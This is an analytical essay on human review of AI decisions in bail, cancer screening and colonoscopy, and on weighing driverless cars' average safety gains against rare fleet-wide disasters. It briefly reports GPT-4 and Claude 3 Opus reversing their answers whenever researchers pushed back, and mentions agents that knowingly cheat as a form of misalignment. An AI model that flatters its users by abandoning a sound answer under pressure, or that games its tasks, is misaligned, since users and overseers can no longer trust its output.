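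The tool would have done worse by itself, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who didn't need it, and so would the language model Llama 3. Software easily beat judges in the New York simulation, but the results may differ because that simulation jailed as many people as the judges did, while the Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail far more often than the judge required it. The tool may have ranked defendants well but set too low a threshold for cash bail. The Wisconsin results are also interim, cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and come from one county and an old model.

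A recent review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Some judges may still be worth listening to when they disagree with a tool. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites research by Victoria Angelova and colleagues in which about 10% of judges outperformed a tool that predicts reoffending. A court that could identify those judges might let them overrule the tool and tell the rest to follow it, but only if predicting reoffending were all that mattered.

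Language models also make review harder because a judge can argue one into changing its answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus questions about abortion and affirmative action. Both models reversed their answers every time the researchers raised standard counterarguments. Newer models may change their answers less readily, but a judge who tests a model by arguing with it risks getting her own opinion back and mistaking it for confirmation.

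### Doctors with AI support

The best evidence that people and AI can do better together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

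| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. ecancer presents the drop in cancers between screenings as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial shows that AI support wasn't much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

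The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more with AI support, but only 11 fewer surfaced later, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead doctors to treat women for cancers that would never have hurt them. The trial didn't measure deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis.

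At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so it tested AI as a helper and a way to allocate work. Its results don't show what would happen in a hospital where AI made the decisions and a radiologist only checked them.

Human review has worked less well in diagnosis from written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If that gap is real, the doctors were a poor filter, because they gained almost nothing from access to a model that diagnosed better than they did.

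In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled many experiments and found that, on average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Stronger models have since appeared, but the Boston emergency study tested o1 and physicians separately, so it doesn't show how well a physician reviewing o1's answers would have done.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

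Automation bias is the tendency of a human reviewer to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in an experiment that Sánchez describes. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
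|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts did far worse when given a bad suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong much more often than a real product's would be. No patient's health was at stake either, so the size of the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

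An AI's failure to flag a problem can mislead people too. In another small study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers looked at mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. In a third experiment, 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but mistakes planted in a language model's advice still made their reasoning worse.

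People also make the opposite mistake and override a system that was right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right. One likely reason they deferred to the AI less than Dratsch's radiologists did is that many of them had already committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

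Reviewers need to know when the machine is wrong, so telling them to trust it less, or to trust it more, won't solve the problem. A reviewer who could reliably recognize its errors would have little need for it.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become worse at the task they are supposed to check. The main evidence is a 2025 study of four Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI.

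This was a comparison over time, so something else may have changed. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors tired or rushed. According to The Hospitalist, detection fell at every clinic, but by very different amounts.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

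| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and that no group's later performance differed significantly from its starting level. They suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI in their other procedures. That is plausible, but the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

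Even a temporary loss of skill matters for review, since a reviewer works alongside the system every day. Someone who only approves a machine's decisions also gets much less practice than a colonoscopist, who still performs colonoscopies.

### Why review weakens as systems improve

Suppose a system gets a share $e$ of cases wrong. The reviewer catches a share $c$ of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share $f$ of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is

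$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Review therefore reduces errors only if

$$f < \frac{e}{1-e}\,c$$

For a reviewer who sees 50 cases a day and catches 80% of the errors, this gives:

| System's error rate | How often she meets an error | Correct decisions she can overturn before review adds errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Five times a day | 1 in 11 |
| 1% | Every two days | 1 in 124 |
| 0.1% | Every 20 working days, or about once a month | 1 in 1,249 |

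In the last row, a reviewer who wrongly overturns just 1% of correct decisions makes about ten new errors a month to prevent at most one. She is also unlikely to keep catching 80% of the real errors. People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, and a month of seeing correct answers strongly encourages her to think that checking is a waste of time. Her employer may not notice the decline, because it would take more than a year and a half to see how she handled 20 real errors.

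Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. A hospital could plant known errors among the software's ratings to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. Someone would have to remove the planted errors before they affected a patient.

Counting every error equally undervalues review when the errors it catches are worse than the ones it introduces. If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, the reviewer in the last row can order unnecessary scans for up to 8% of the patients whom the software rated correctly and still do more good than harm. Reviewing a very accurate system is justified only if its rare errors are much worse than the ones the reviewer introduces.

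### Four ways to arrange review

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every case | Mistakes that are plain from the file or the patient, such as sending home someone with a severe asthma attack | Rare mistakes among thousands of correct decisions, and anything that happens too fast |
| A person reviews the cases that software flags | Cases in which the software has detected a problem, such as a dark traffic signal | Confident mistakes, and attacks that look ordinary |
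| A person and the software judge separately | Mistakes that only one of them makes, such as an altered image that fools software but not people | Forged evidence that fools both |
| The person affected appeals | Wrongful refusals and detentions | Mistakes that the person never discovers, or that nobody can undo |

Reviewing is less boring when software flags which cases to check. If it flags a tenth of its cases and those contain 60% of its errors, the reviewer encounters errors six times as often as they would if they checked every case. But no one reviews the other 40% of errors, which may include the most dangerous ones, as when chatbots underrated 23 psychiatric emergencies with high confidence.

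Reviewers can't be influenced by an AI's answer if they judge the case without seeing it. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and that a second person decides the case when they disagree. In simulations on their ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. Most of the gain came from using more of the AI's correct answers. It was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When a disagreement arose because the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, since people tended to find the same cases hard. It also needed a second person in 22–49% of cases.

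Suppose human review works as a majority vote among two people and a machine. If their errors are independent, the vote errs less often than the machine alone only if the machine's odds of being right are lower than the square of each person's odds. People who are right 90% of the time have odds of 9 to 1, so the vote helps only if the machine's odds are below 81 to 1, which means an error rate above about 1.2%. If the machine errs in 5% of cases, the vote errs in 1.9%. If the machine errs in 0.1%, the vote errs in about 1%, ten times as often as the machine alone.

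Someone who appeals a decision has a strong motive to find the error and has information that isn't in the file. For example, a defendant may know that he missed court last year because he was in hospital. But to appeal, he needs to know that software influenced the decision, and he may need a lawyer. He also won't appeal an error that led to his release. Someone hit by a car or a weapon can get compensation at best from an appeal, and Barakat didn't even get an admission that the strike on his vehicle was a mistake.

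None of these arrangements would reliably have exposed the software that used cost as a proxy for need. Each patient's score looked reasonable on its own, the doctors who reviewed referrals corrected little of the bias, and patients had no way of knowing that healthier people had gone ahead of them. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing tens of thousands of patients at once. Epic's sepsis model went unexamined for similar reasons. Sánchez points out that clinicians see its alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well it works across a hospital. To find and stop faults like these, someone has to check decisions in bulk against what later happened and have the authority to switch the system off.

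## Weighing an average gain against rare large losses

Checking decisions in bulk can reveal a fault that steadily harms people, like the one in the cost-based hospital software, but not a fault that nothing has triggered yet. Anyone deciding whether to use AI therefore has to weigh a gain that shows up in the records every year against a loss that may never happen.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI system does $B$ less harm each year than the people it replaces, but has a yearly probability $q$ of a shared failure that would do harm $L$. The expected yearly harm from that failure is $qL$, so the system does less harm overall only if

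$$qL < B \quad\Rightarrow\quad q < \frac{B}{L}$$

If driverless cars save 1,000 lives a year and a shared fault would kill 50,000 people, the cars save more people than they kill, on average, when the chance of the fault is below 1,000 / 50,000 = 2% a year. That is equivalent to one such fault every 50 years, which is how long the cars take to save 50,000 people.

Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put American road deaths in 2024 at 39,345 in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. If driverless cars did 5% of the driving and halved the death rate on it, they would save about 1,000 lives a year. A fault that killed 500 people would cancel that gain only if it happened twice a year. A loss of 50,000 lives would be far larger than any on record and would require something like a hostile software update that made millions of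 cars swerve into traffic.

The rule works only if the gain and the loss are measured in the same unit. That is easy when both are deaths. For a bail tool, someone would have to decide how many wrongful detentions are as bad as one missed reoffender. The estimates of this ratio that Chouldechova cites range from 2.6 to more than 15, so the choice of estimate could change the threshold almost sixfold.

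### Why a clean record doesn't settle the probability

A year or two of crash data may be enough to estimate $B$, but by the rule of three, it takes about 150 years without a disaster to show that $q$, the yearly probability of one, is below 2%. Ten years without a disaster are weak evidence, because they would happen 82% of the time if $q$ were 2% and 35% of the time if it were 10%. At 10%, the shared fault would kill, on average, five times as many people as the cars save.

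A bigger fleet doesn't make it faster to learn how often fleet-wide faults happen. Three million cars provide evidence about ordinary crashes a thousand times as fast as 3,000 cars do, but a year without a fleet-wide fault counts as one clean year for either fleet. Koopman and Widen warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that a defective update or a large power cut could invalidate forecasts that assume independent failures. Each software update also makes earlier clean years less informative.

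Engineers can estimate the risk without waiting by dividing the disaster into steps that happen often enough to measure. Suppose they introduce two serious shared faults a year, testing misses one in ten, and one in twenty of the missed faults kills many people before anyone can stop it. The yearly probability of disaster is then about 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1%. Engineers can estimate the one-in-ten figure by planting faults and counting how many their tests catch. The one-in-twenty figure is harder to estimate, because a fault subtle enough to pass the tests may also be hard to notice in use. If half of the missed faults were deadly, the probability would be about 10%.

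Near misses help estimate how often a whole fleet shares a fault. Within about a year, Waymo had fleet-wide problems with school buses, a blackout, standing water and construction zones, so shared faults are evidently not rare. Nobody has reported a death from any of these problems, but four cases are too few to rule out that about half of all such faults are deadly.

Stress tests can target deadly errors directly, for example by simulating a city in which the power and the mobile network fail together, but they cover only disasters somebody has thought of. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson uses the term "conscious unawareness" for suspecting that one hasn't thought of an important outcome, and says there is no consensus on how to choose rationally in that situation.

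### The case for not waiting

Caution can kill people too. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known version of this argument in 2017, using a model of American road deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
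| Time until the cars do 80% of driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Launching early saved more lives over the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them over the near term too. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and says this did not influence the work.

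The early scenario plausibly assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more, but Waymo's record suggests that improvement doesn't require mass sales of mediocre cars. The company reached its 82% reduction in injury crashes with a few thousand vehicles, whose total mileage is less than a hundredth of 1% of what Americans drive in a year. A regulator in 2020 could have kept fleets small until the cars drove much better than people, without losing most of the learning. This doesn't justify further delay now that one company's cars seem much safer than human drivers.

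RAND describes factors such as how fast people buy the cars and how much they drive, but not a fault that affects a whole fleet. Including such a fault would not necessarily change the result. The early launch saves 520,000 more lives than the late one, so it would take more than ten extra disasters of 50,000 deaths each in 50 years to cancel its advantage. But if the cars did 80% of American driving, a single disaster could kill far more than 50,000 people.

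Public reaction could change the result more easily. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best time to launch was probably somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose a backlash after an early launch would prevent the cars from ever saving anyone, and a late launch carried no risk of a backlash. The early launch would then save more lives on average only if the chance of a backlash were below about 47%.

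So far the reaction has been milder than that. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a woman in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year, but Waymo kept expanding. Koopman and Widen cite a survey in which people would tolerate driverless cars that were four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo is five to six times as safe by its own count of injury crashes. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool for trying other assumptions, calls the factors behind all such projections deeply uncertain.

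### Is one disaster worse than many accidents?

Austria held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in a train fire at Kaprun. In 2010, 552 people died on Austrian roads, but as Stefánsson points out, few would call that a catastrophe. Someone who thinks 50,000 deaths in one day are worse than 1,000 a year for 50 years will find the 2% threshold too lenient. If they consider the one-day disaster three times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.7%.

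It is less clear that most people think this way. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed surveys about risks with equal expected deaths and found more evidence against an aversion to concentrated losses than for it, although an early survey, *Equity and Public Risk*, found that most people had this aversion. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for a disease expected to kill 600 people, one with a certain outcome and one a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When told that 400 people "will die" under the certain programme, 78% preferred the gamble, but when told that the same programme "saved" 200 people, 72% preferred it to the gamble.

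Regulators can still choose to be stricter about large accidents, and several European countries limit how often accidents of each size may happen. Suppose a regulator tolerates one accident every 100 years that kills at least 10 people. If it cared only about expected deaths, it might tolerate one every 1,000 years that kills at least 100. If it were especially averse to large accidents, it might tolerate one of that size only every 10,000 years.

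A consequentialist can include in $L$ whatever makes concentrated deaths worse, such as overwhelmed hospitals or a village losing both its doctors. But concentration can also reduce harm. Rheinberger and Treich quote Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four planes is defective. Each person's risk is the same whether they fly together or separately, but if they take separate planes, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn. For a consequentialist, a disaster's size doesn't make it worse except through its consequences.

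On a rights-based view, each victim's claim not to be killed is equally strong whether she dies alone or with 49,999 others. Larger death tolls therefore get no extra weight on this view either, but the distribution of risk matters. Stefánsson describes a choice between letting Ann die for certain and giving Ann and Bob independent 50% risks of death. One person dies on average in both cases. Choosing Ann's death guarantees that they won't both die, but it is unfair to Ann. Confining driverless cars to one city would similarly limit the largest possible loss by putting all the risk on its residents. The economist Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that avoiding catastrophe conflicts with spreading risk equally when people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend his result to dependent risks, such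 as those created by a shared fault.

### When the gain brings new harm to one group

Total deaths can fall even as deaths rise among some groups. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a driverless car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They also imagine cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They note that, according to a European Commission ethics report, no category of road user should face greater risk, even if total harm falls.

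A consequentialist would reply that banning Goodall's car would lead to 900 more deaths a year, and that these deaths matter no less because nobody can name the victims. It is usually better to repair the car. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 Americans by 2009 and saved 50,457 between 1975 and 2017. Many of those killed were children. Manufacturers redesigned the airbags to reduce the danger, and it would have been wrong to accept the deaths because airbags saved more people overall when a safer design was available.

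The rights-based answer depends on what each person could reasonably object to. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses Johann Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they all get the same vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. A third leaves 999,000 children healthy but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the doctors know.

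The second and third vaccines both lead to about 1,000 deaths. Frick thinks the second is the best of the three and the third is the worst. In his view, the second is in every child's interest beforehand, while nobody could justify the third to the children who are certain to die under it. By this reasoning, people can accept a driverless car that reduces everyone's risk, but pedestrians who never ride in cars can object to Goodall's car.

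Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. If the doctors lost the list of the 1,000 doomed children, every child would again have a 99.9% chance, and the third vaccine would become acceptable although nothing about it had changed. A car company could exploit this by not finding out whom its cars fail to detect. Frick can partly answer this because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would cost too much, and a company with crash records from millions of miles can usually afford to check. Waymo's records show large gains for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so Goodall's example doesn't describe its cars, but a smaller group, such as wheelchair users, could still be worse off.

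Zameska (2025) raises a more basic problem for the break-even rule in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Suppose you must either fire a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet at a person, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because if it is empty, you owe nobody a justification. Someone who might be in the box could fairly reply that her life is in as much danger as the life of the person facing the revolver.

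### Harms that nobody can undo

Every death is irreversible, but some decisions also remove the chance to correct a mistake. A hospital that replaces its triage nurses with software can't quickly rehire them if the software fails. Stefánsson suggests that people who face a possible catastrophe might postpone the decision or choose an option that leaves them free to change course.

A consequentialist can put a value on that freedom. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being sound, in which case it saves 1,000 lives a year for 30 years. Otherwise it has a flaw that will kill 50,000 people, which a year of testing would reveal:

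| | Lives saved if sound | Lives saved if flawed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, with no way back | 30,000 | −50,000 | 22,000 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 29,000 | 0 | 26,100 |
| Launch now, and withdraw after 500 deaths if it is flawed | 30,000 | −500 | 26,950 |

The ability to undo a decision can be a reason to act sooner. Launching a system at once is better than waiting if someone can withdraw it in time, but waiting is better if the launch is irreversible.

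The rights-based answer gives more weight to who bears the risk and who agreed to it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines when people can justify risky but useful activities to one another. Compensation could help justify a wrongful night in jail, but someone who has died can't be compensated. Koopman and Widen also object to exposing today's road users to extra danger so that later ones will be safer. That objection doesn't apply to a car that is safer for everyone from the start. If a drunk driver kills someone during the year of testing, that loss is irreversible too, although many rights-based views treat failing to prevent a death as less serious than causing one.

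### Would greater capability solve the problem?

One reply is that mistakes will shrink as AI improves. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define a mistake as harm that a system causes without knowing it will. Such harm comes from a lack of ability or information, so they think more capable AI is a major part of the cure. They consider it relatively implausible that a mistake alone would cause severe harm, except in military uses or in research that creates a dangerous technology. By severe harm they mean significant harm to humanity, a much higher threshold than 50,000 road deaths.

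They are probably right about many of the triage failures. A better model should recognise that an asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences may be close to collapse. A better car could cross a dark junction without human help, which would also prevent queues like the one that formed in San Francisco.

But ability can't always make up for missing information. Shah and colleagues give the example of a medical system that reads only digital records, when doctors often pass on important facts by word of mouth. Predicting costs more accurately would still have sent help to the wrong patients. KataGo was already superhuman when weak play beat it. More capable language models also tend to make more similar errors. Shah and colleagues classify an agent's knowing cheating as misalignment rather than a mistake. They consider misalignment the greater danger and propose different remedies.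 Greater capability may also speed up the loss of human skill, since people will hand over more decisions to a system that rarely fails.

Greater capability can also add only so much to the gain. If human drivers did the 5% of American driving in the earlier example, about 2,000 people would die each year. Cars that never killed anyone in ordinary driving would save all 2,000 instead of 1,000, which would raise the threshold from 2% to 4%. Beyond that, better cars can improve the balance only by making a shared disaster rarer or smaller.

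### Staged rollout, caps and withdrawal

For systems that need more assurance, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions with a separate safety system, and deploying it in stages. If a company sends new software to 1% of its cars first, a fault that would have killed 50,000 people might kill 500. Staging works well for faults that appear quickly, but if only a blackout triggers a fault and blackouts happen once every two years, a two-week trial will miss it about 98% of the time. Waymo's school-bus fault had reached most of the fleet by the time of the first known incident. Staging also delays repairs, so a company should move faster when the new software corrects a dangerous fault.

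A cap on fleet share limits the harm from a fault, even one that nobody has detected, but it may not improve the balance between lives saved and lives lost. If a regulator cuts the fleet in the example to a tenth of its size, the cars save 100 lives a year instead of 1,000 and a shared fault kills 5,000 people instead of 50,000, so the threshold is still 2%. The cap improves the balance only if harm grows faster than the fleet, as it does when stalled cars block one another or casualties overwhelm hospitals. If harm grew with the square of the fleet's size, the smaller fleet's fault would kill 500 people and the threshold would rise to 20%. In both cases, the smaller fleet saves 900 fewer lives a year.

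Capping each company's share instead of the total would preserve more of the gain. Ten companies with independent faults would have about ten times as many disasters, each a tenth as large, so expected deaths would stay the same but the worst case would be much smaller. If the companies shared a supplier or a mobile network, one fault could still stop all their cars.

The power to withdraw a system has little downside until someone uses it. It works when harm builds slowly enough for people to notice, as with the school buses, but not when a hostile update does most of its damage in ten minutes. Whoever holds the power must also be willing to use it. A company loses revenue whenever it stops its cars, so a regulator should be able to stop them too, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits. The stop itself must be safe, because a command that halted every car where it was would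 recreate the San Francisco gridlock.

Withdrawal also becomes harder as people depend more on the system. If driverless cars make 5% of a city's trips, buses, taxis and private cars can replace them for a month. If they make 80%, and many residents have never learned to drive, switching them off could keep nurses from getting to work. A cap on their use may keep withdrawal possible, even if it looks too strict when judged only by lives saved each year.
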